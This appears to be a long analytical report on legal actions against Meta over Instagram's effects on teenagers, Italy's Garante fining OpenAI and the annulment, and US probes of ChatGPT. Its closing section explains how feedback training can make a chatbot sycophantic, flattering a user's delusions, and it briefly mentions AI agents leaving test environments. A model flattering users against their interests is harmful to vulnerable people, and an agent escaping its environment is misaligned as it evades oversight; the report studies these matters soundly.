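New Mexico's case went to trial first, so its record shows how the internal research was used as evidence. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid quotes a May 2020 presentation that called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens". Arrows in one of its graphics led from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". Meta's staff evidently believed that notifications kept teenagers on the app, which was evidence for the first half of the causal path, from the app's design to the time teenagers spent on it.

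Other documents described the effects. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it late at night, when they would otherwise probably have been asleep. In June 2023 Meta's researchers reported that younger users felt most strongly that the app interfered with their lives. Damon McCoy, an expert on platform safety, testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs."

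Meta produced both the 2022 and the 2023 research after the states had announced their investigation, so it had already been warned.

These figures are good evidence of what Meta knew, which mattered because New Mexico's law covers false or misleading statements that a company makes knowingly. They are weaker evidence that Instagram caused the harm. The 18.3% figure measures how many teenagers showed certain behavior, and some of them might have slept badly or neglected their homework without Instagram. A Meta researcher who wrote that the app harmed teenagers might have been relying on what teenagers said about themselves. A company that believes its product is harmful may be wrong, but it has little basis for telling parents that the product is safe.

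### Why the states sued over design

Much of parents' worry about Instagram is about content, such as posts that praise starvation. But section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides, so a state that sued Meta over a user's post about dieting would probably lose.

A claim about design tries to avoid the problem by not depending on what users post. A notification at two in the morning can keep a teenager awake even if the post it links to is harmless. Meta itself also supplies the filter that narrows a girl's nose and is responsible for its own false statements about safety. New Mexico therefore based its complaint on Meta's conduct "in designing and maintaining its products" and avoided suing it as a publisher.

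Ranking is the hardest feature to fit into this theory, because ranking other people's posts is much of what a publisher does and the harm often depends on which posts the software picks. New Mexico's evidence on exploitation shows the difficulty. In an internal test in June 2019, Meta found that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens." An employee wrote in October 2020 that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Meta built the software that made these introductions, which supports a claim about its conduct, but an introduction is dangerous only because of who the adult is and what he then writes.

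Judges disagreed about which claims section 230 barred. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversaw the joint suit, was also hearing many private lawsuits against Meta and other platforms. In November 2023 she ruled on the private plaintiffs' claims one feature at a time. She held that section 230 barred them from treating endless feeds, recommendation algorithms or the lack of default time limits as design defects, because a platform could fix these only by publishing users' posts differently. She let them proceed with claims about appearance-altering filters, poor parental controls and Meta's failure to warn users of risks it knew about.

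In October 2024 she applied much of this reasoning to the states. Section 230 barred parts of their unfairness claims, but she let them pursue their claims that Meta had misled the public. The states therefore went to trial with a stronger case about deception than about design, which had been their main concern in 2021.

Biedscheid was more receptive in New Mexico. According to the state's justice department, he rejected Meta's section 230 defense and ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance. Volack and Zahn (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, report his finding that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations. These features are all at or near the center of the federal dispute over section 230. The two judges considered different claims under different laws, but their views of what counts as publishing are hard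 to reconcile.

Meta could also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate how anyone selects and presents speech. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts under its own standards. It left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to a user's behavior, and Instagram's ranking relies heavily on behavior. Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that the First Amendment protected Meta's choice of when to notify users about its own content. Misleading commercial statements receive much less protection, which was another reason to plead deception.

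### What research on teenagers can show about cause

The judge in New Mexico had strong evidence that teenagers' mental health there was getting worse. The share of high school students who felt persistently sad or hopeless was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013. Major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled over roughly the same period, and the adolescent suicide rate for 2019–2023 was 31% higher than for 2009–2013.

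Youth depression rose fairly steadily in New Mexico and across the country from 2009 to 2023, with a sharper rise around the pandemic. This matches the spread of social media and smartphones, but it would also match anything else that grew over those years, so the trend alone doesn't show the cause. New Mexico also had more youth depression than other states, where teenagers had the same apps. Unless teenagers in those states used the apps much less, something besides Instagram must explain the difference. The state's own health department pointed to abuse, neglect, violence and poor neighborhoods.

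Surveys that compare heavy and light users have a different weakness, because depression can itself lead to heavy use. Suppose a town has 2,000 teenagers, and 300 of them are depressed before any of them gets the app. Depressed teenagers sleep badly and have long nights to fill, so 200 of the 300 become heavy users and 100 become light users. The remaining teenagers divide so that each group has 1,000 members. A survey would then find depression in 20% of heavy users and 10% of light users, even though the app had not made anybody depressed.

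An experiment can deal with this problem. Researchers would have a random half of the teenagers give up the app for some weeks, then compare the two groups. But a girl who quits Instagram by herself loses touch with friends who still use it, so the experiment might understate what she would gain if they all quit together. A few weeks may also be too short to affect depression. Meta could run a more specific test by giving randomly chosen users fewer notifications, but this would show how the change affected their mental health only if the company measured mental health as carefully as it measures time spent on the app.

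Meta put into evidence a report on social media and adolescent health by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The Academies' committee concluded in 2023 that published research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population. It listed gun violence, climate change, poverty and isolation among the other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health. New Mexico relied on the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which warned that excessive and problematic use "can harm" children and named likes, autoplay and endless scrolling among the features that may encourage such use.

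The two documents can be reconciled. An app could seriously harm a minority of teenagers, help some and have no effect on most, which would make the average effect small and hard to detect. This is probably the most sensible reading of the evidence, but it leaves open how large the harmed minority is.

### How much each claim depended on the science

The states had chosen claims that needed very different amounts of this evidence.

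| Claim | What a state had to show | Did it need proof that the apps made teenagers ill? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Meta misled people about risks that mattered to them | No, though there had to be a risk to disclose |
| Children's data | Meta collected data from under-13s without the required parental consent | No |
| Unfairness, under a test like the FTC's | The features caused substantial injury or were likely to | Partly, since lost sleep or compulsive use might be enough |
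| Public nuisance (New Mexico) | Meta contributed substantially to a harm to the community | Yes |

New Mexico tried its deception and nuisance claims separately. A jury heard the deception claims, brought under the Unfair Practices Act, from February 2 to March 24, 2026. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. They counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

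This measure includes a causal question about the effect of information. A girl who would have stayed off Instagram had she known the risks counts as a violation even if she was happy there. The jury's number is also rather rough. It equals about 38% of the 195,453 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in March 2024, but many more teenagers would have passed through that age group over several years. Nobody could have established what each of them would have done with a proper warning. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal.

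The nuisance claim required the judge to decide whether the platforms had harmed young people in the state. MLex's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies* (2026) reports that, after a second trial in May, he found that problematic social media use is "a cause" of the youth mental health crisis and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the nuisance. Meta could therefore be liable even if poverty and violence had done more damage.

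In his finding about problematic use, Biedscheid cites the 2023 advisory, a 2026 advisory that links frequent social media use to worse cardiovascular health, and a Stanford psychiatrist who had seen "an explosion" of patients addicted to digital media. None of these isolates the effect of Instagram. The evidence on exploitation is more direct, because Meta's own tests traced some of the contacts to its recommendations. But an expert's estimate that 70,784 children in New Mexico suffered technology-facilitated sexual abuse in 2023 was not limited to Meta's apps.

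### The $942 million in New Mexico

The only parties to the case were the State of New Mexico, represented by Attorney General Raúl Torrez, and Meta Platforms, Inc. The reported award consists of the jury's $375 million penalty and a $567 million fund that the judge ordered on August 6, 2026. About $420 million of the fund is for treating children and teenagers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over child protection failures*, and the rest is for prevention, screening and public awareness over five years.

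The state had wanted much more. In May it asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). By June it was asking for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*).

For five years, Meta must also limit how long minors in New Mexico can use its apps, stop sending them push notifications overnight, hide like counts by default and block them from sending or receiving nude images. It must warn users prominently about the risks and report publicly to the court twice a year. The judge declined to order strict age verification, which he thought was for the legislature to decide.

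This judgment is separate from a much larger one in October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### The $18 billion settlement

The trial in the joint suit began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. They wanted changes to the apps and roughly $200 billion in penalties. Meta settled eight days later, before the court had decided whether its features were unfair or its statements deceptive. Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026).

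Totals in the press differ because they were counted differently. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an agreement with 51 attorneys general worth up to $17 billion. Meta (2026) announced about $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. Meta's list includes Texas, which California's omits, and The Texas Tribune reports that Texas negotiated a separate settlement of over $1 billion. Together the agreements cover 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. New Mexico had its own judgment. *Meta Reaches $18B Settlement With States* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Florida, which had helped lead the investigation in 2021, refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak.

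Both totals are maximums. Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of its figure in annual installments over ten years. It will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok, which were not defendants, adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay a matching amount. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion, which is roughly what ten equal installments of the firm $12.7 billion are worth today at 5% interest.

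The changes to the apps apply to users under 18. The states obtained them by agreement, including several that Gonzalez Rogers had ruled private plaintiffs could not demand by alleging a design defect.

| Feature | Could private plaintiffs call it a design defect? (2023 ruling) | What Meta agreed to in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No default time limit | No | Two hours a day across both apps, unless a parent lifts the limit |
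| No block at certain hours | No | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Endless feed | No | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Ranking by algorithm | No | A non-personalized feed that teenagers can choose or parents can require |
| Timing of notifications | No | Muted during school hours and overnight, with some exceptions |
| Appearance-altering filters | Yes | Ban on cosmetic surgery and extreme makeup filters |

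Calvert notes the criticism that some of these terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. Meta consented to the terms, so no court had to decide that question.

The settlement mostly limits how long teenagers use the apps, though direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. It leaves the apps' features in place. Neither Meta nor California mentions a ban on endless scrolling, and ranking stays on unless a teenager or parent chooses otherwise. Limiting time makes sense if the problem is too much time online, but it does less for a girl who spends her hour and a half a day watching videos about dieting. However, Meta must also maintain its content restrictions for teenagers and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

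Most terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last only five unless YouTube and TikTok join. If they do, the limit falls to one hour per app and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The auditor can easily check whether the app locks at midnight, but it will be harder to check whether Meta has found the teenagers who claim to be adults, and every limit depends on identifying them.

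The agreement also creates an independent foundation to study social media and teenagers' well-being, using data that Meta's users consent to share. The foundation may be able to answer some of the causal questions the states raised in 2021, particularly if Meta lets it vary features at random. If it only observes volunteers, it will struggle, as earlier surveys did, to separate the app's effects on teenagers from differences in how unhappy teenagers use it.

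## ChatGPT in Italy: an emergency ban, a fine and an annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), acted against ChatGPT ten days after a data leak and did most of its investigating afterwards, whereas the state attorneys general investigated Instagram for almost two years before they sued Meta. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, €15 million. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 because OpenAI had established itself in Ireland while the Garante was still working on the case, which made the Irish regulator responsible. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

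### From a leak to an emergency ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On March 20, 2023, a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. According to the final decision in the case, Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the problem lasted about nine hours and affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in that time, including up to 440 in Italy.

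The Garante read about the leak in the press and opened an investigation. On March 30 its president signed an emergency order that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The leak featured in the news of the ban, for example in AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), but it was not one of the order's grounds. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which reproduces the order in English translation, shows that there were four:

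1. OpenAI gave no information to users or to other people whose data it had collected.
2. It had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models.
3. ChatGPT's answers about people did not always match the facts.
4. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

After the leak drew officials' attention to the service, they noticed other problems. Anyone who opened an account could see it had no age check, which helps explain how the Garante could act within ten days. The order does not explain why the matter could not wait for a board meeting. Carlo Blengino criticized this omission in a mailing-list post that Benedetto (2023) quoted in a reply. The board ratified the order on April 8.

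OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After a video meeting on April 5, the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to end the ban. It had to publish a notice about training and show it to users before they registered. It had to let both users and non-users object to the use of their data and have false information about themselves corrected, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age and change its legal basis for training on their data.

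The other two conditions had later deadlines. By May 15, OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling people that it had probably collected their data. It had to agree on the campaign's content with the Garante first. By May 31, it had to propose a proper age verification system.

OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT became available in Italy again. It later hired the company Yoti to check users' ages using a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. That is probably true of the age checks, which OpenAI promised only after the ban, but less clearly true of the other changes. OpenAI had started work on its legal assessment in January 2023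 and had updated its privacy policy two weeks before the order.

For the publicity campaign, OpenAI's chief technology officer gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in two newspapers, set up a web page and offered to make an educational video with the Garante. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it and that the campaign would not reach enough people. OpenAI then proposed radio and television messages, which the Garante also considered inadequate.

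### Why a language model fits the law badly

Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has a legal basis. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party. The company has to choose its basis before it starts using the data and tell people what it is. An online shop can do this easily because it needs a customer's address to deliver her order and can tell her so when she pays.

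A language model learns to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI excluded sites with large amounts of personal data but said it could not exclude all of it, because the model needed some to learn how language works and to answer questions.

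Suppose a newspaper reports that the police suspect a pharmacist called Marta of fraud, and a month later that prosecutors have cleared her. A company copies both articles from the web and trains a model on them. Marta has never used the model, so she has no contract with the company. To get consent, the company would have to find her and everyone else who appears in the text. No law obliges it to train a model, and it is neither saving a life nor performing a public task. The only remaining legal basis for using her data is legitimate interests.

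A company that relies on legitimate interests must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, who can object. But Marta can object only if she knows that the company has her data, and she has no reason to read the privacy policy of a service she does not use. If she objects after the training, the company can delete the two articles from its data, but this does not remove their influence from the model.

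The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate. If the model generates a false claim that Marta went to prison, there may be no stored sentence to correct, because the model produces its answers word by word. OpenAI told the Garante that it would try to correct such an error with further training and, if that failed, would stop the person's information from appearing in answers. Blocking Marta's information would remove the false claim along with the true one that prosecutors had cleared her.

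European regulators had no common position on any of this when the Garante imposed its ban. Two weeks later the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities coordinate their work, set up a ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce's report of May 2024 gave only preliminary views. The Board went further in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training a model on personal data, but only if the developer meets the legal test for relying on them in the particular case. One relevant factor is whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. The Board also warned that unlawful training can affect whether later use of the model is lawful.

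The opinion gave regulators a common method for examining a model, but it did not decide whether OpenAI's training had been lawful. The Garante could not use it, because it had adopted its final decision the month before.

### What remained of the four grounds

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on January 26, 2024, and adopted decision 755 on November 2. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) dates the announcement to December 20. Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month publicity campaign.

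| Concern | Emergency order, March 2023 | Decision 755, November 2024 | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for training | OpenAI had no suitable basis | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one before launch | Part of €9 million |
| Transparency | OpenAI gave people no information | The privacy policy was in English only, hard to find and silent on training | Part of €9 million |
| Age checks | Children could get unsuitable answers | OpenAI did not check ages or parents' permission | Part of €9 million |
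| False statements about people | Answers did not always match the facts | No finding; the Garante sent the file to Ireland | None |
| The leak | Not a ground | OpenAI did not notify the Garante | €320,000 |
| First publicity campaign | Not yet ordered | OpenAI did not run it as ordered | €5.68 million |

The charge about legal basis changed most, from whether anyone may train a model on scraped text to whether OpenAI had followed the required process. In the emergency order, the Garante objected that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis for training on people's data. A few days later it told the company to rely on either consent or legitimate interests, and OpenAI chose legitimate interests. The final decision left the Irish regulator to judge whether that choice was lawful. The Garante found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any basis by the day of the launch, because the company's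 first draft assessment was dated February 24, 2023, almost three months later.

OpenAI replied that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered the service and used it. The Garante answered that the law applies when a company offers a service, whether or not it expects the service to succeed. This seems right, since people in the EU could use ChatGPT for free from the first day.

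The complaint about age checks also became easier to prove. The Garante dropped the charge under Article 8, on children's consent, because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users rather than consent. It then pointed out that OpenAI's own terms required teenagers to have a parent's permission, and that the company had no way of knowing whether they had it. The Garante did not identify a child who had received a harmful answer.

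A company must normally report a data breach to the competent authority within 72 hours. OpenAI reported the leak in time, but only to the Irish regulator, which it expected to inform the others. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at that point, and created its Irish subsidiary only the next day. The Garante therefore held that OpenAI should have notified the authority of every affected country. The Garante treated the breach itself as minor.

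More than a third of the fine was for the failed publicity campaign, a violation that had not yet occurred when the investigation began. The total was about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum questions whether the amount was proportionate, since it was not far below the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a company known for mass facial recognition. But it considers the findings hard to dispute.

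### What became of the false statements

The charges of January 2024 still included the Garante's concern about false statements, which the FTC also took up in the United States. OpenAI answered that it had warned users since launch that ChatGPT could be wrong. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models invented facts less often than its main competitors' models. But a model with a lower error rate than its competitors could still make far too many false statements about real people.

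The Garante quoted the European taskforce's view that OpenAI trained its models to generate text, not necessarily to supply accurate information. The taskforce added that users were still likely to believe the answers. OpenAI therefore had to warn them clearly, but it had a duty of accuracy even with a warning. These requirements did not specify how often a chatbot may be wrong about people or how much correction is enough.

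The Garante did not decide the point. OpenAI was still changing its models to make them more accurate, so the Garante classed any violation as continuing and sent the file to Ireland. It did the same with the question of whether legitimate interests could justify the training. These were the two issues that most concerned how a language model works. The issues the Garante kept were mostly about notices, deadlines and sign-up procedures, which it could have examined in much the same way at any other website.

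### How the Irish regulator became responsible

Article 56 of the GDPR sets up a "one-stop shop" so that companies do not have to answer to every national authority over the same conduct. If a company's processing affects people in several countries, the authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment leads the case and is the company's single point of contact, though it must work with the other authorities concerned. The one-stop shop does not cover companies with no establishment in the EU, so each national authority can act against them within its own territory.

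OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT. It incorporated OpenAI Ireland on March 24, 2023, but under the GDPR an establishment must be a real and lasting operation, not only a registered company. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognized OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, twenty days after the Garante sent its charges and eight and a half months before the Garante fined the company.

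The Garante knew this posed a problem and tried to solve it by dividing the case. It reasoned that Ireland now had jurisdiction over continuing violations, but that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 15. It therefore had to give each violation an end date. It held that the failures over legal basis, transparency and age checks were complete on November 30, 2022, the day of the launch. Yet when it assessed how serious they were, it wrote that they had lasted four months, until March 30, 2023, which seems inconsistent with its finding that they were complete on the first day.

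### The judgment of March 2026

OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the fine and the new campaign. The appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On March 21, 2025, the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On March 18, 2026, Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision.

In the judgment, published as Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceeding in January 2024, when OpenAI had no EU establishment. The GDPR has no rule on what should happen to a case once the company has one, so she turned to a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which is not binding but which she treated as an authoritative guide. According to the opinion, if a company creates its main or only EU establishment during a proceeding, the case moves to that country's authority and continues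 there, unless an authority has already taken a final decision. The Garante had not taken one by February 15, 2024, so it should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

The Garante relied on the opinion's statement that the problem "mainly" concerns continuing violations. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her view, the Board meant that a company's establishment is more likely to change during a long violation than a short one.

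She also objected to how the Garante had divided the case. She reasoned that it is often unclear whether a violation is over or continuing, and that a court would have to examine the violation itself before deciding which authority was competent. One company could also face two authorities over the same service, as OpenAI did here. The Garante's own conflicting dates support this objection.

The Garante also argued that the law in force at the time of a violation should determine who punishes it. The judge answered that the facts had changed but the law had not. She then checked the exceptions that let a national authority act without the lead authority, such as urgent temporary measures and cases that affect people in only one country, and found that none applied.

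OpenAI had raised nine other objections, including that it had not broken the rules on legal basis, transparency and age checks, and that the fine was excessive. Since the Garante had no power to issue the decision, the judge did not rule on them. She made each side pay its own costs because the questions were new.

### Whether anyone can still decide the case

Law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) considers the ruling consistent with earlier Italian case law, but the two precedents in the judgment are weak support. In both, Italy's highest court accepted the Garante's power over an organization that had a company or a stable presence in Italy. OpenAI never had either, so if such a presence were always necessary, the Garante could not have lawfully opened the proceeding. The better argument for the ruling is that it gives companies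 and regulators a clear test, which depends only on whether a final decision came before or after the establishment. Other European authorities that were investigating OpenAI had also sent their files to Ireland.

Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape*, find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), their main worry is that the court took the case away from Italy without holding that Ireland could judge what OpenAI did before February 2024. The leak is the hardest example, because the deadline for reporting it passed before OpenAI Ireland existed. They fear that no authority may now have jurisdiction, and that other foreign companies could launch first and choose a regulator later. They want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

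The gap may be smaller than they fear. Under the 2019 opinion, a transferred case continues before the new authority, which would make little sense if that authority could not consider earlier conduct. A company that copied OpenAI would also need a genuine establishment, and until it had one, any national authority could ban its product. But the Garante's reading was plausible, since the ChatGPT taskforce had also written, in a footnote, that authorities should transfer proceedings over violations of a "continuing or continuous nature". Regulators and a court have read the same opinion differently, so a ruling from the Court of Justice would be useful.

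The Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The day after the judgment, the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which came out on May 28. In early June an appeal was still a possibility.

ADVANT Nctm expected the Irish regulator to take up the charges. No public record shows that it has decided any of them, including the question of false statements. It has acted on other companies' AI training. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object. In August 2024 it went to court over the use of posts on X to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned current or planned training that the regulator could still influence. It has less reason to hurry over ChatGPT's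 first four months, which ended in March 2023.

### The cost of ten and a half months

The Garante had ten and a half months, from the emergency order to the day Ireland took over, to reach a final decision. It sent OpenAI a first set of questions in April 2023 and received the answers in May. It did not send the second set until October. OpenAI submitted its written defense to the charges in March 2024, after the Garante had lost jurisdiction.

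Some of the charges did not need that long. By the end of May 2023 the Garante had the old privacy policy, knew that OpenAI had not reported the leak to it, and had seen the failed campaign. If it had charged those violations that summer, it could probably have decided them before February 2024. On the court's reasoning, OpenAI's later move to Ireland would then not have affected the result. The move was foreseeable, since OpenAI Ireland had existed since March 2023. The Garante could have investigated the harder questions about training and accuracy separately.

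Once Ireland had taken over, the Garante could have sent it the whole case and tried to influence the outcome. In an Irish case against WhatsApp, objections from other authorities led the European Data Protection Board to require a much higher fine. The Garante instead kept the charges it had already built and lost on all of them. The emergency order had required far less evidence and brought Italians a privacy notice, a way to object and age checks within months.

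## ChatGPT in the United States: three years of changing questions

The FTC also looked into the March 2023 leak and ChatGPT's false statements about real people, which had troubled the Garante, and sent OpenAI a long list of questions that summer. American officials have kept investigating ChatGPT, but their questions have changed. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that ChatGPT wins people's trust by agreeing with them and then gives them harmful advice, and that OpenAI had falsely called it safe.

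### What the FTC asked in 2023

On July 13, 2023, The Washington Post published a partly redacted 20-page civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. According to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, the FTC asked 49 questions and requested 17 classes of documents. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's privacy and data security practices were unfair or deceptive, and whether the company had treated people unfairly or deceptively in ways that created "risks of harm to consumers", including damage to their reputations.

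ChatGPT can harm the reputations of people who have never used it. A restaurant owner may lose customers without learning why if ChatGPT shows diners a false claim that she once poisoned a guest. The FTC asked how OpenAI tested for false or disparaging statements about individuals, how it handled complaints, and whether it treated public figures differently. The agency also asked about the sources of the training text, the removal of personal information from it, and the March leak.

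Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the FTC also asked for complaints about any harm listed as a "safety challenge" in the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's document on the model's risks. In effect, the FTC used the company's own list of risks as a list of harms to look for.

This demand was more specific than the CFPB's notice to the college accreditor because it identified a recognizable kind of conduct, making false statements about real people. But the phrase "risks of harm to consumers" could cover almost anything a chatbot does. OpenAI is not known to have challenged the wording.

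The FTC could have built an easier case on advertising. It requested OpenAI's public statements about the accuracy and capabilities of its products, and any research on what consumers understood. Investigators could have compared those statements with OpenAI's test results, which is much simpler than proving that a false sentence from ChatGPT caused somebody to lose her business.

More than three years later, the FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of the investigation. That does not mean it cleared OpenAI. In October 2026 it sent new demands, but those concern AI agents that left their test environments.

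### The study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC turned to children and teenagers. The commissioners voted 3–0 to use the agency's section 6(b) power to send orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders concerned chatbots used as companions, which people talk to as they would to a friend. The FTC said that talking this way may lead young users to trust a chatbot and form a relationship with it.

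The FTC asked the companies how they:

- measured, tested and monitored harmful effects, both before and after release;
- made money from users' engagement;
- developed and approved the characters that chatbots play;
- informed parents about risks and enforced age limits; and
- used personal information from conversations.

The people at risk were now the users themselves. In 2023 the FTC had asked whether OpenAI's products caused a specific injury, damage to somebody's reputation. In 2025 it asked seven companies what "negative impacts" they had looked for and how they had measured them. The answers could help the FTC define an injury and choose a test, the parts of a theory of harm that an agency is least able to work out from outside the companies.

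Under *Morton Salt* the FTC may also use the answers in a later case. No report from the study seems to have appeared.

### How training can make a chatbot too agreeable

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It can arise from a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The ratings may come from paid reviewers or users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But people often like an answer because it agrees with them.

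Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbors are sending him messages through their porch light. The chatbot could gently question this and suggest that he talk to someone he trusts, or it could tell him that he is unusually observant. A hypothetical developer has expert reviewers and ordinary users score both answers from 0 to 1, then trains the model toward the one with the higher combined score.

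| Answer | Reviewers' score | Users' score | Combined score if users count for 20% | Combined score if users count for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the belief | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Praises the man | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With these scores, training favors the flattering answer once users' share of the weight exceeds about 56%. The developer may have raised that share only to make the product more pleasant, without anyone at the company wanting the man to believe in the porch light.

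In December 2025 a large bipartisan group of attorneys general sent 13 AI companies a letter warning them of the legal risks of this problem (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). They wrote that giving too much weight to short-term user feedback can make a model validate users' doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. They cited OpenAI's account of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They also linked sycophantic or "delusional" answers to several deaths, hospitalizations for psychosis and a poisoning.

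The attorneys general then listed state laws that the companies might be violating. These laws require businesses to warn of risks, protect children's privacy online, and avoid selling defective products or engaging in unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices. The letter also called sycophancy a "dark pattern", a term for design that steers people against their own interests. The states had thus identified an injury, a causal path and several possible legal duties six months before New York served its subpoena.

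They asked for "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before release, permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and a recall if a company could not control dangerous outputs, but they still did not specify how much agreement is too much. Their definition of a delusional output was also so broad that it included any false output, and every chatbot on the market produces some.

### Florida's complaint

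Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. It opened an investigation on April 9, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General investigation into OpenAI over alleged harms* (2026) lists national security and ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University among the investigation's early subjects. The state also started a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the gunman's chat logs with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

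On June 1, less than eight weeks after opening the civil investigation, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit has ten counts, ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports. They include violations of the state's consumer protection law, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The suit's lists of unfair and deceptive practices do not mention national security.

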